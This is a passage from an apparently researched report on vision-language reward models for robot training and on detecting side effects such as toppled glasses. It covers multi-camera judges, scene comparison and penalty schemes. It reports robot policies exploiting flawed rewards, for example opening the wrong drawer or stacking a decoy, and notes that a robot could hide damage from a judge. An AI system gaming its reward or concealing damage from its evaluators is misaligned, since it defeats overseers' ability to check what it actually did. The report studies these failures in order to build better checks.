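All five Robometer training runs raised both success and wrong-object failures. Wrong-object failures rose 9.2 points more with Robometer than with the completion signal. Three more training runs per reward on a second machine gave a similar result. The effect was smaller with a second starting policy and a different drawer layout, where Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8.

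In that second setting, Luo and colleagues compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Training mostly changed attempts that had achieved little. Across the five training runs, 302 attempts that had previously failed without opening either drawer far enough became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures, in which the policy opened the wrong drawer. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures.

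The behaviour also carried over to a physical robot. Luo and colleagues built a full-scale copy of the cabinet and ran the policies on a real arm, with 120 attempts for each condition and no further training. Wrong-object failures made up 8.3% of attempts with the starting policy, 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after training on the completion signal. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the completion signal, but the difference between 17.5% and 20.0% could easily be due to chance.

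### When the robot opens both drawers

A judge can reject a wrong-object failure just by seeing that the requested change is missing, as in the FailBench cases where the robot moved the wrong object. The last column of the table comes closer to measuring side effects because it counts every attempt in which the robot pulled out the upper drawer, which the instruction didn't mention, whether or not it also opened the middle one.

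Most of the increase in that column still comes from failed attempts. Luo and colleagues give a breakdown over eight training runs per reward, again in percentage points:

| What the robot opened | Robometer | Completion signal |
|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer only | +4.8 | +10.8 |
| Both drawers | +5.1 | +3.7 |
| Upper drawer only | +10.2 | +1.9 |
| Neither | −20.1 | −16.4 |

When the robot opens both drawers, it does what the instruction asks and also changes something else, as in the example of the mug and the glass. Such attempts rose by 5.1 points with Robometer and 3.7 with the completion signal. The 1.4-point difference has an interval of about 2.4 points either way, so the experiment doesn't show that Robometer is worse than a perfect target-only signal on this measure. The two signals differ more clearly in the successes that leave the upper drawer alone. About half of the additional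 successes under Robometer involved both drawers, compared with about a quarter under the completion signal.

The result for the completion signal itself is more relevant to the two-image judge. This signal is always correct about the middle drawer and gives no credit for opening the upper one, yet successes that opened both drawers became more common (the interval for the increase is 1.4 to 6.0 points). This fits the earlier example, in which training on a mug-only reward made damaging successes more common. The evidence is limited, though, because the corresponding increase in the second setting was 1.8 points, with an interval that just includes zero. Pulling a drawer out a little further is also a much milder side effect than breaking a glass.

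### Why accuracy and rising success give no warning

Before trusting a reward model, a laboratory would usually check that the model scores successes higher than failures, and then that the policy succeeds more often during training. Robometer passed both checks in the drawer task.

Luo and colleagues measured the first with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850. When the comparison included only wrong-object failures, it was 0.539, barely better than guessing, while against all the other failures it was 0.914. Wrong-object failures made up 72 of the 424 failures, or 17%, so the overall figure mostly reflects the easy comparisons:

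0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

In the second setting, Robometer's AUROC against wrong-object failures was 0.372, so it usually scored attempts on the wrong drawer higher than successful ones. Its overall AUROC was still 0.813. Of the 16 attempts with the highest scores, 13 were wrong-object failures.

The check is even less useful for collateral damage. If the mug reaches the shelf but the glass falls over, the attempt counts as a success, so a judge could give it the maximum score and still have an AUROC of 1.

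Robometer's mistake seems to be about which drawer the instruction means. Luo and colleagues rescored the same frames with different instructions. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still averaged higher, 0.75 compared with 0.60. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, the average was below 0.02 for every outcome. Robometer's score therefore depended on the kind of action but hardly on the drawer named in the instruction. RoboReward-8B made a similar mistake.

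The success rate can reveal that a policy has learned to earn reward without doing the task. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an assembly task in which the rewards from a vision-language model increased during training, but the policy never completed the task. In the drawer task, however, the success rate rose along with the wrong-object failures, so it gave no sign of a problem.

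Success rates are also the main evidence that these reward models work as training rewards. In *Robometer*, Liang and colleagues used the model to train a real robot for up to 45 minutes, and its success rate on a simple task rose from 20% to 85%. With a smaller version of RoboReward, the success rate reached 55%. They attribute the difference to RoboReward often giving full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object, a kind of error that Luo and colleagues later found in Robometer too. Liang and colleagues also state that training with Robometer taught the robot to avoid collisions and wrong objects, but a success rate from 20 trials can't confirm that it learned to avoid collisions.

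Lee and colleagues trained a different robot arm with RoboReward-8B. Its success rate rose from 5% to 50% at putting a toy monkey on a towel, and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. With rewards from a person, the robot reached 75% and 90% on the same tasks. In simulation, they also found that more accurate reward models led to more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

This correlation is compatible with the drawer results because it concerns only success at the requested task. RoboReward's five-level scale has the same limit. It rates the final state from no relevant change to every task requirement met, and no level covers damage to other objects.

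### A check before training

Robometer gave the starting policy's successes an average score of 0.64, its wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. Under the exponential reweighting formula described earlier, gentle training makes a kind of attempt more common if its average reward is above the overall average. Most other failures achieved little and scored close to zero, which kept the overall average well below the wrong-object score. Wrong-object failures should therefore become more common, even though successes scored slightly higher.

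Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that a laboratory can carry out before training:

1. Let the starting policy make a few hundred attempts.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Expect wrong-object failures to increase if their average score is higher than that of the attempts they could replace.

The check took 120 to 512 attempts in their experiments, at most about a tenth of what one training run uses. A simulator or a person watching the videos can supply the labels. All nine of their predictions held, and they had made seven of them before training.

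The strongest test used a different task, in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube beside it. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it usually did so instead of stacking the target. The relevant comparison was therefore between decoy stacks and target stacks, not between decoy stacks and all attempts. Robometer happened to give higher scores when the cube came from one of the two positions, whichever cube it was. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that the policy would come to choose a decoy of nearly the same red more often if the decoy was in that position, but not if the two cubes swapped places.

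The effect of training with Robometer depended on where the cubes stood. In the placement Luo and colleagues had flagged, it raised wrong-object stacks from 20% of attempts to 69%. With the cubes swapped, these stacks fell from 18% to zero. As Luo and colleagues had predicted, the same drop occurred in a third arrangement, where training alternated between the reddish decoy and a blue one.

A laboratory could use this check for collateral damage if it labelled each attempt with anything else the robot disturbed. But someone must recognize the damage to label it, so the check can't reveal a broken latch that nobody has noticed.

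### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues then changed the frames that Robometer receives. After each attempt, a program restores the simulator to each of the eight recorded moments. It moves every object not named in the instruction back to its initial position, leaves the robot and the named objects as they were, and renders the scene again. Robometer scores these new frames with the same instruction. In the drawer task, the upper and lower drawers therefore appear in their initial positions in every frame, whatever the robot did to them.

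This lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, and barely changed the score of successes. Training on the new reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, close to the results for the completion signal. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, three training runs ended with no wrong-object stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, 10.8% of attempts were wrong-object failures, compared with 24.2% after ordinary Robometer training.

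The improvement came from moving the objects back. When Luo and colleagues rendered the scenes a second time without changing anything, wrong-object failures still increased in both tasks. The fix requires no labels or changes to the reward model, but training must run in a simulator that can restore earlier states.

However, the repair also hides side effects. Attempts that differ only in what happened to the upper drawer now produce the same frames and therefore the same reward, so the robot can't be rewarded or penalized for opening the wrong drawer. In the frames, the same program would stand the toppled glass up again and put the spoon back near the edge of the table, which would make the glass as undetectable as the broken latch. The only possible trace would be the position of the robot's arm, which the program doesn't change.

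The training results fit this reading. Attempts, successful or not, in which the robot opened the upper drawer rose by 4.7 points under the repaired reward and 5.0 under the completion signal. The repair therefore removed the extra openings that Robometer had encouraged, but it didn't teach the robot to leave the drawer alone. Wrong-object stacks disappeared in the other task because the robot had to stop stacking the decoy to stack the target, whereas a robot can knock over a glass and still put a mug on a shelf.

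Luo and colleagues also tried an opposite rule, which cancelled the reward if any unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. In 85 of its 88 successes on the drawer task, the starting policy had also nudged another drawer by more than that, so almost every success lost its reward. After training, wrong-object failures fell from 72 to 29 out of 512 attempts, but successes also fell, from 88 to 25. The threshold was far stricter than the 20 mm used to count a drawer as opened, so the result doesn't show how a looser threshold would perform.

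### From eight frames to two

Robometer and RoboReward-8B both received eight frames in these experiments. Luo and colleagues also tested LIV, a model that scores how well one image matches an instruction, using only the final frame. In this test, the policy's network stayed fixed and training only selected among 24 noise patterns that steer its movements. In all four training runs on the stacking task, wrong-object stacks with the blue decoy rose from 15–21 out of 64 attempts to 36–53. They didn't reliably increase with the reddish decoy, and none of the six LIV runs on the drawer task showed a clear increase in wrong-object failures.

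Rewards based on one frame and on eight frames can therefore both lead a policy to the wrong object. Two frames probably wouldn't always prevent this, particularly in the drawer task, where the first and last frames already show which drawer has moved. But nobody has tested two-image judges in this setup, and their error rates could be quite different.

A larger difference is the kind of mistake. The upper drawer was in the camera's view, and the reward models rewarded opening it because this looked like the requested action. A falling glass looks nothing like a mug reaching a shelf, so there is little reason to expect a judge to reward it. The judge is more likely to leave out a penalty, and the result for the completion signal is the better guide to what happens then. The experiments also cover only two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and don't test hidden damage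 or objects that leave the picture.

A limited search found no experiment that trained a policy on a true before-and-after reward and also counted side effects. Tan and colleagues' robot training is partly similar, because each hop compares two moments, but their 95% success rate doesn't measure what else the robot moved. A direct test would reward a policy using only the first and last images and record the movement of every other object, as RoboPRO does. It would also train a second policy on a perfect signal for the target object. Comparing the two policies would separate damage caused by the judge's mistakes from damage that any reward for the target alone would allow.

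## Adding cameras and comparing the whole scene

Extra cameras show a judge more of the scene, and comparing the whole scene makes the judge account for everything it was shown. These remedies fix different problems, since a second camera alone wouldn't help with the fallen glass, and even a thorough comparison can't reveal a vase that no camera covers.

Researchers have tested extra cameras much more than whole-scene comparison, but those tests measure only how well a judge follows the requested task. None of the results below measures how often a judge detects a side effect.

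### Three cameras instead of one

Tan and colleagues built Robo-Dopamine for several cameras because the robot's arm can block a front camera's view of a detail that a wrist camera shows. Liang and colleagues tested whether the extra cameras help on RRM-Bench-1K, their set of real-robot videos. For each video, they put images from its own camera in the judge's main slot and images from the run's other cameras in the remaining slots, then scored the same one-second steps as before.

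Their measure is again Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for gains and losses, where

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | Macro-F1, one view | Macro-F1, several views | Losses caught | Reported losses that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine-GRM-3B | 0.384 | 0.483 | 40% → 48% | 14% → 16% |
| Robo-Dopamine-GRM-2.0-4B | 0.483 | 0.569 | 52% → 57% | 16% → 22% |
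| Flora-Rewarder | 0.541 | 0.524 | 47% → 44% | 17% → 15% |

The 3B model scored above 0.474, the score for always answering "closer to completion", only with extra cameras, and it improved mostly at recognizing gains. Its F1 rose from 0.566 to 0.724 for gains but only from 0.202 to 0.242 for losses. With several cameras, about five in six of the losses it reported were still false alarms. The newer 4B model improved more evenly, but nearly four in five of the losses it reported were false alarms.

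Flora-Rewarder did slightly worse with added cameras, though its views were tiled into a single picture as its documentation specifies. On runs with three cameras, the drop could be due to chance. Robo-ValueRL, which works only with several cameras, scored 0.416, below the score for always answering "closer". A judge therefore needs a good way to combine the views it receives.

Liang and colleagues compared a poor main view of the task plus the run's other two cameras with a good view alone. The combination did better for all five evaluators that have separate inputs for different cameras: the four Robo-Dopamine models and SOLE-R1, which takes one outside view and one wrist view. This is the best evidence that a second camera can supply what the first one misses, at least when the missing evidence concerns the task.

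Robo-Dopamine may have improved partly because it no longer received the same image in every slot. GPT-6.1 Sol never had that handicap. The multi-view version of its Pair queries gave it three images from each moment instead of one. On 205 clips with three synchronized cameras, Sol's Macro-F1 rose from 0.635 to 0.727, and its F1 for losses rose from 0.348 to 0.514. GPT-5.6 Terra gained 0.042 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 0.022.

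Sol's result is the most relevant to a two-image judge, because the model compared two moments without seeing the rest of the run. It also beat a majority vote of its separate answers for the three cameras by 0.048, so it was combining evidence across views. The gain from the added cameras was almost as large (0.086) when all three gave a good view of the task. But the two moments were still only a second apart. The prompt was also still about progress on the task, so Sol would have had no reason to use evidence from a third camera aimed at the fallen glass.

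All four general-purpose models in the comparison did better with the majority vote than with the joint input when they judged the whole video in one Sequence query. Adding images to a query can therefore be worse than asking about each camera separately.

The choice of main camera also changes the verdict. Liang and colleagues ran seven evaluators twice on identical input from 18 clips, then ran them again with a different camera in the main slot. Agreement on whether the robot had moved closer to its goal fell 10 to 49 percentage points more with the swap than with the identical rerun. A robot trained on such a score could therefore earn different rewards for the same behaviour, depending on which camera was listed first.

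### Telling the model where the cameras are

A vision-language model usually has to work out from the images alone how two views fit together. *AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also supplies the camera geometry. For each task, *AnyviewMeter* adapts a separate copy of Robometer, the reward model whose effect on training Luo and colleagues studied.

Their method represents each small patch of an image by the line of sight running through it. If c is the camera's position and d is the direction of the line, the model receives

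ray = (d, m), where m = c × d

Here × is the cross product, so m encodes the line's position in space as well as its direction. These six numbers let the model relate a patch in one view to patches in another.

Tu and colleagues also changed how the model combines frames. The original Robometer passes information only from earlier parts of the input to later ones, so with two cameras, the first camera's frame could influence how the model processes the second's, but not the reverse. The new version passes information in both directions between frames from the same moment.

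In four simulated tasks, this joint model's error in estimating progress was 41% to 69% lower than that of an ordinary fine-tuned model that scored each camera separately, with the scores then averaged. In the cube-stacking task, with the camera far to one side, the average error fell from 0.143 to 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the benefit came from the exchange between frames. Adding the rays to a model that already had this exchange lowered the error on the cube-picking task by another 10% to 14%. With a single camera, the rays lowered the error on that task by 14% to 27%.

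Adding cameras and averaging their scores can make a judge worse. In one test of the original Robometer, scores from the best camera had a correlation of 0.788 with true progress. Averaging them with the worst camera's scores lowered the correlation to 0.434, and averaging the scores from all five cameras gave 0.501.

On three tasks with a real robot, the joint model's average error was 0.081, compared with 0.103 for averaging. These recordings contained no failures. Tu and colleagues made the tests harder by reversing, freezing or briefly rewinding successful recordings, but none of these edits adds collateral damage such as a fallen glass. They also haven't yet trained a policy on the model's scores. As they point out, geometry can't recover evidence that is blocked from view, although another camera might capture it.

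### Only the last image from the extra cameras

The judge in *RoboJev* uses fewer images, receiving only the last one from each extra camera. On 268 attempts by the SO-101 robot arm, the judge received an overhead view and a wrist view, and its balanced accuracy was 95.2%. This doesn't show that the extra views helped, because *RoboJev* didn't test the same model with and without them.

The closest comparison suggests that the extra camera views added little. Before any training on robot data, the model behind RoboJev scored 87.7% on the SO-101 attempts with four frames from the main camera, and 88.1% with ten frames and the two extra views. The number of frames and the prompt also changed, so the separate effect of each change is unknown. On 80 attempts at tasks that RoboJev hadn't trained on, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 96.3% from four main-camera frames, while RoboJev scored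 92.5% with its larger set of images.

A judge that gets only the last image from an extra camera may not be able to tell whether the robot caused a side effect. Suppose the camera covers a corner of the room that the main camera can't see, and its last image shows a vase on its side. Without an earlier image from the same camera, the judge can't tell whether the robot knocked the vase over or it was already on its side. A final image of the floor would be enough for the spoon, because the main camera's first frame shows that it began on the table. In general, though, a judge looking for side effects needs a before-image from every camera. Robo-Dopamine's queries include these images.

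RoboJev's definition of success also covers only the instruction. It counts a dropped object or a wrong placement as a failure but doesn't mention damage to other objects. The paper warns that a low average error doesn't make the judge a safety monitor, and that frames spaced far apart can miss a spill.

### Google DeepMind's robot judges

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER models are vision-language models for planning and checking robot tasks. In *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, Graesser and Xu (2026) present judging from multiple cameras as one of that version's main improvements. They note that many robots have an overhead camera and a wrist camera, and that a model has to combine their views into one picture of the scene at each moment and over time. In their example, the model uses several views to decide when a blue pen is in a black holder.

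Graesser and Xu published separate success-detection scores for one camera and for several, but warn that the scores aren't comparable. The two tests contained different examples, so the difference in scores doesn't measure how much an extra camera helps.

According to Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Robotics ER*, version 1.6 was deprecated on 31 August 2026 and version 2 is the latest. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) emphasize video instead of extra cameras. The new model judges success from raw video instead of still snapshots, to catch spills, slips and misalignments during a task. It sorted video frames into five levels of task progress with 57.4% accuracy.

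Spills are often side effects, so this is a useful step. But Hansen and Xu don't report how many spills the model caught, or whether it reported spills unrelated to the task. Video also helps most with events that leave no trace. Spilled coffee is still on the table at the end, so a two-image judge could see it if the camera covered that part of the table and the judge was asked about the coffee.

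### Comparing two scenes object by object

A judge that has to answer for the whole scene can start by ignoring the instruction. It first lists every change between the two moments, and only then sets aside the change that somebody asked for. Computer-vision researchers call the first part of this scene change detection. For a robot at a table, it could work as follows:

1. Park the arm in the same place for both images, or use its recorded joint positions to work out which pixels it covers. Mark anything behind the arm as unknown, not as unchanged.
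2. Line up the two images. If the camera is fixed, points on the wall or the table's edge show whether something has bumped it. If the camera moves, use its recorded position.
3. List the objects in each image, with the position, outline and orientation of each.
4. Match every object in the first list with the same object in the second, and leave it unmatched if nothing fits.
5. Report matched objects that have moved, tipped over or changed shape. Report unmatched objects from the first list as vanished, and those from the second as newly appeared.
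6. Remove differences that lighting, a change of viewpoint or measurement error could explain.
7. Set aside the requested change.

In the mug example, the list would contain a mug that moved to the shelf, a glass that tipped over and a spoon that vanished. After the last step, the glass and the spoon would remain on the list.

None of the specialized models in RRM-Bench-1K does this. They return progress values, grades, signed changes or estimates of the time remaining, and SOLE-R1 adds a written explanation. The survey by Liang and colleagues includes a few methods that do part of it. SPARTA measures progress using tracked outlines of objects, and GORDON measures the distance to a goal over a graph of objects. Liang and colleagues note that tracking objects can reveal changes that a single similarity score for the whole image averages away. But these methods use objects to measure progress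 towards a goal, and don't report what else moved.

The robot tests therefore do not establish how accurate whole-scene comparison is or how often it raises false alarms. Ni and colleagues' disturbance measure compared whole scenes, but it used positions read from a simulator. A judge with cameras has to estimate those positions, and each step of the estimation can introduce errors.

When a judge compares lists of the objects in two images, an object missing from one list looks like a change. Graesser and Xu show a picture of tools in which Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 correctly found two hammers, one pair of scissors, one paintbrush and six pairs of pliers. The previous version, 1.5, miscounted the hammers and paintbrushes, missed the scissors and pointed to a wheelbarrow that wasn't there. If a model made those mistakes in only one of the two images, the comparison would wrongly show that scissors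 had vanished or a wheelbarrow had appeared. Google chose this one picture to show an improvement, so it is weak evidence of how often such errors happen.

The prompt also affects which changes can be detected. The sample prompt in Google's documentation limits the list to ten items, which is fine for a demonstration but would leave out some of the objects on a crowded table. If a glass is missing from both lists, comparing them won't show that it fell.

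**Matching them.** One common approach gives each possible match a cost, based on how far apart the two objects are and how different they look. The program then chooses the set of matches that minimizes

total cost = sum of the costs of all matches + u × number of unmatched objects

where u is the cost of leaving an object unmatched. Suppose that matching the upright glass with the fallen one costs 0.8, because its outline has changed so much. If u is 1, leaving both unmatched would cost 2, so the program matches them and reports that the glass tipped over. If u is 0.3, leaving both unmatched costs only 0.6, and the program reports that one glass vanished and another appeared. Both reports reveal a change, but only the first describes the accident correctly.

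The program should also check whether a missing object's original place is still visible. If the spoon's place on the table is visible and empty, the spoon has moved. If the mug now hides that part of the table, the spoon may still be there, and the program should record "unknown".

### Viewpoint, lighting and small movements

Camera movement is easy to mistake for object movement. For example, if a camera has a 60° field of view and produces an image 640 pixels wide, an object 1.4 metres away that slides 1 cm sideways moves about 4 pixels in the image. Turning the camera by 0.4° also moves everything near the centre of the image by about 4 pixels. Lining up the background corrects this. Otherwise, the program might report that every object on the table had moved.

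A slide directly away from the camera is much harder to see. In the same picture, a glass 8 cm wide is about 32 pixels across, and moving it 1 cm further away makes it about a fifth of a pixel narrower. A second camera at the side would show the full 4-pixel shift. So whether a judge could enforce RoboPRO's 1 cm threshold would depend on the direction of the slide and where the cameras are.

The rays from *AnyviewMeter* suggest a way to separate the two kinds of movement when a camera has deliberately changed position, as a wrist camera does. For two rays, Tu and colleagues calculate

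R = d₁ · m₂ + m₁ · d₂

where the dot means multiplying matching components and adding the results. R is zero exactly when the two lines cross or are parallel. If a point on the glass hasn't moved, the lines from both camera positions must cross at that point, so R must be zero.

Suppose the camera starts at (0, 0, 0) and sees the rim of the glass one metre ahead, at (0, 0, 1). The camera then moves up one metre, to (1, 0, 0). The first ray has d₁ = (0, 0, 1) and m₁ = (0, 0, 0). Directions can have any length, because their length doesn't affect whether R is zero.

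- If the glass stays where it was, d₂ = (−1, 0, 1) and m₂ = (0, −1, 0), so R = 0.
- If it slides 10 cm sideways, d₂ = (−1, 0.1, 1) and m₂ = (0, −1, 0.1), so R = 0.1.
- If it slides 10 cm further away, d₂ = (−1, 0, 1.1) and m₂ = (0, −1.1, 0), so R = 0.

A nonzero result means the two images don't show the same fixed point, but the result can be zero even when they don't. In the third case, the test misses a real movement that another camera could catch. Tu and colleagues use this calculation to help a model combine views, so using it to find side effects is an extrapolation. That use would also need accurate camera positions, and they haven't yet established how sensitive their own method is to calibration errors.

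Lighting changes need a different filter. A shadow darkens a patch of table but isn't an object, so a program that compares lists of objects is less likely to report it than one that subtracts pixels. Reflections and transparent objects are harder to handle, and a drinking glass is both reflective and transparent.

To set its thresholds, a laboratory could photograph an untouched table many times, at different hours and with the arm returning to its parking place. Any movement the program reports must be an error. If unmoved objects almost never appear to shift by more than 5 mm, the program can ignore anything smaller. It would miss real movements below that threshold, but few of those would matter.

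### How false alarms add up

A comparison of the whole scene has more chances to be wrong than a question about one mug. Suppose there are 20 objects on the table and the program wrongly reports a change in 1% of those that haven't moved. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a clean run is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

To keep this below 10%, the error rate per object would have to be about 0.5%. In the earlier training example, false alarms in 10% of careful successes were already enough to let damaging runs become slightly more common.

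Adding cameras can raise or lower the false alarm rate. If three cameras each check all 20 objects and any one of them can raise an alarm, there are 60 chances for an error, and 45% of clean runs get a false alarm. If at least two cameras must agree about the same object, the rate drops to 0.6%. But that rule would also discard a change that only one camera can see, such as the spoon on the floor. A better rule would require agreement only from cameras with a clear view of the location being checked.

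These percentages are invented, and real errors are rarely independent. A change in daylight could affect every object and every camera at once, so agreement between cameras would be less reassuring than the calculation suggests.

Even a correct list can include movements that nobody would mind, and deciding which detected changes deserve a penalty is a separate problem.

### What each remedy could catch

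The table shows what an error-free judge could report about the mug example under each remedy, assuming one of the extra cameras covers the floor.

| Change | More cameras, question about the mug only | One camera, whole scene | More cameras, whole scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass on its side | Not reported | Reported | Reported |
| Spoon on the floor | Not reported | Reported as missing | Reported on the floor |
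| Broken latch | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Whole-scene comparison is enough for the glass, but showing where the spoon went requires a second camera. If the robot had pushed a drinking glass off the table instead of the spoon, the second camera could also show whether the glass had broken. Checking a vase outside the first camera's view requires both a camera that covers it before and after and a question to the judge that includes it.

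Neither remedy detects the broken latch. The closed door looks the same from every angle whether the latch is intact or broken, so the earlier argument about identical images holds for any number of cameras. Listing and matching objects uses only those images, so in both cases it finds a closed cabinet before and after.

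## Checking explicitly for side effects

A list of everything that changed on the table doesn't show which changes to penalize. The glass may have fallen because a person bumped the table, and a bowl may have moved because the robot had to reach past it. An explicit check sorts these cases by applying the same questions after every run.

### A check in six steps

The check below combines parts that researchers have mostly studied separately.

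1. Before the robot starts, list the objects that the instruction doesn't ask it to change, and note the state each one should keep.
2. After the run, ask a separate question about each object on the list. The judge can answer "unchanged", "changed" or "cannot tell".
3. For every change, estimate the probability that the robot caused it.
4. Set aside the changes that the task needed.
5. Rate the harm of the remaining changes, on a scale where 1 is as bad as completing the task is good.
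6. Subtract the total from the reward for the task.

As a formula,

reward = T − λ × (sum of p × h over the remaining changes)

where T is 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 if it didn't, p is the probability from step 3, h is the harm from step 5, and λ sets how heavily harm counts.

We can estimate p from past runs. Suppose the robot topples the glass in 20% of runs, and the judge reports a toppled glass in another 1% because a person knocked it over or the judge misread the image. Then p is 0.20/0.21, or about 0.95.

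Now add a plate to the mug example. Nobody touches it, but a reflection makes the judge report that it moved. With λ set to 1 and invented values for p and h, the check gives:

| Object | Judge's answer | p | h | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | Changed (on its side) | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| Spoon | Changed (gone from the table) | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Plate | Changed (false alarm) | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
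| Cabinet door | Unchanged | – | – | 0 |
| Latch | Cannot tell | – | 0.5 | Undecided |

If the latch adds nothing to the penalty, the reward is 1 − 0.52 = 0.48. A careful run with the same false alarm earns 0.95, so training would favour the careful run by a wide margin. But the true harm totals 1.0, half of it from the latch, so a fully informed check would have given a reward of zero.

The judge can still miss damage to objects that aren't on the list. *RedVLA* (2026) describes three runs in which a robot arm hit a wine bottle while following instructions such as putting a bowl on a plate. None of the instructions mentions a bottle, so the list has to come from the before-image or from an inventory of the room. Only the inventory would include a vase that was never in view.

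Asking about every object also takes computing time. The success judge in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* takes five frames as input and returns a single character, "1" or "0". These and other simplifications made it about ten times faster than the version it was based on and improved its results. Sending a separate query for each of 20 objects would undo much of that speedup.

### Asking a model what went wrong

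Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of step 2 in *"Task Success" is not Enough*. They collected 175 videos of household tasks and arranged them into 114 test cases. Each case includes one video in which the gripper does the job well and others in which it reaches the goal in an undesirable way. In one of the undesirable videos, the gripper bumps a pot of eggs while moving a spatula to the edge of a table, pushing the pot closer to the edge. In most of the videos, the gripper is a grabber tool that looks like a robot gripper, operated by a person outside the picture.

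GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model, received up to 30 frames of each video and an open-ended request to describe any undesirable behaviour. In videos that contained a fault, it found 69.4% of the faults that people had marked, and 62.2% of the faults it reported were valid. It reported faults in 106 of the 114 faulty videos, but also in 107 of the 114 satisfactory ones. A reward that subtracted a fixed amount whenever the model reported a fault would therefore penalize good and bad runs almost equally on average.

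Gemini Pro, which could take only 16 frames, made the opposite mistake. It correctly passed 72% of the satisfactory videos but found only 18.2% of the faults, and 44.9% of its criticisms were valid.

GPT-4V's main problem was perception. Among its 262 criticisms, Guan and colleagues counted 116 errors in which it referred to something that wasn't in the video. When they gave GPT-4 a written description of each run instead, it located and explained the fault in 110 of 114 cases. They caution that the descriptions already left out most of the irrelevant detail.

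They then had people check each event GPT-4V mentioned and tell the model which ones hadn't happened. Its precision rose to 98.0%, while recall fell to 62.8%. It now criticized 89 of the faulty videos (78%) and only two of the satisfactory ones. A detection rate of 78% would be just above the break-even point in the earlier training example. But because people did the checking, the experiment shows how much perfect verification would help and doesn't test how well a second model would verify the events.

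This result suggests a way to combine an open question with a list. Guan and colleagues used an open question because nobody can list every possible fault in advance, but it also allowed the model to report faults that did not exist. A judge could use an open question to suggest additions to the list, then check each item again with a narrow question, such as whether the pot is still where it was.

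Comparing runs side by side had mixed results. GPT-4V preferred the good video to the faulty one 95.6% of the time. But when it compared a good video with its mirror image, it rated them equally good in only 3.7% of cases. In the rest, it reported a flaw that wasn't there in one of them.

GPT-4V is now several generations old, and a limited search found no replication with current models. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) reports that training on successful and failed runs made a model much better at pairwise comparisons, but its tests concern progress and failure at the task. In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), the broader of two false-alarm rates for GPT-5.5 was 34% with an overhead view and 78% with all views together, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 28% and 88%, respectively. That setting differs from a table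 with a glass on it, but the figures are a reason not to assume that newer models or extra cameras have solved the problem.

The results also don't carry over directly to two images. Some of the faults in Guan and colleagues' videos are in how the robot moved, such as handing a person scissors points first, and may leave no trace afterwards. But the pot of eggs would be in a different place in the after-image.

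### When the answer is "cannot tell"

The prompt in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* does not let the judge answer "cannot tell". If a judge can give that answer, the reward still needs a rule for scoring it. If the rule treats "cannot tell" as "unchanged", a robot can avoid a penalty by pushing broken glass behind a cabinet. If the rule treats it as "changed", it penalizes a careful robot whenever a mug happens to hide a spoon.

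Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, developed a more detailed rule. Their system scores generated videos of robots, which they use to train the model that generates them. It first describes 32 frames without seeing the instruction. Separately, it extracts the requirements from the instruction and fixes them in a "task contract", then checks the video against that contract. The result is one of the following:

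- a score above zero, if the evidence supports at least some progress
- a valid zero, if the robot failed or the video doesn't show something essential
- an ineligible result, if the evaluation itself broke down or left a requirement unresolved

The learning algorithm compares each reward with the average for a group of videos. A valid zero therefore counts against a run that hides its outcome, while an ineligible result is excluded and doesn't affect training. In one example, the task was to move a box with one arm and keep the other arm still. The system detected no sign that the box had moved, but it couldn't determine whether the other arm had stayed still, so it marked the result ineligible. Li, Lin and colleagues present this as a limitation of their procedure.

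When the images don't show whether a side effect occurred, the decision to score the run zero could depend on whether the robot was able to keep the evidence in view. A zero makes sense for a glass that vanished behind the cabinet, because a careful robot would have left it visible. But no run could have shown the latch's condition, so scoring it the same way would give every run a zero. It would be better to test the latch further or leave the run out of training.

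The contract includes a side condition only if the instruction does. In one video, a robot partly opened a refrigerator drawer but moved the arm that should have stayed still, and it scored 0.595. In another, a robot swept a carton and some peel into a dustpan. The system assessed it "without adding requirements for tidiness or motion style" and gave it full marks. The system also checks its own assessments for conditions that aren't in the instruction. Even if the initial description mentioned a toppled glass, the task score would probably not reflect it. Adding the list from step 1 to the contract would fix this.

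Describing the video before reading the instruction seemed to help. Li, Lin and colleagues tested their system on 60 clips in which the robot failed or the outcome wasn't visible. Without this step, the system gave a positive reward to six clips with each of the two models tested. With it, the system gave a positive reward to none with Doubao 2.1 Pro and three with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The differences are small, the reference labels were generated automatically, and the team had used the same clips during development.

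### What would have happened anyway

Step 3 depends on what the judge compares the final scene with. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) call this state the baseline. They separate it from the deviation measure, which determines the penalty for departing from the baseline.

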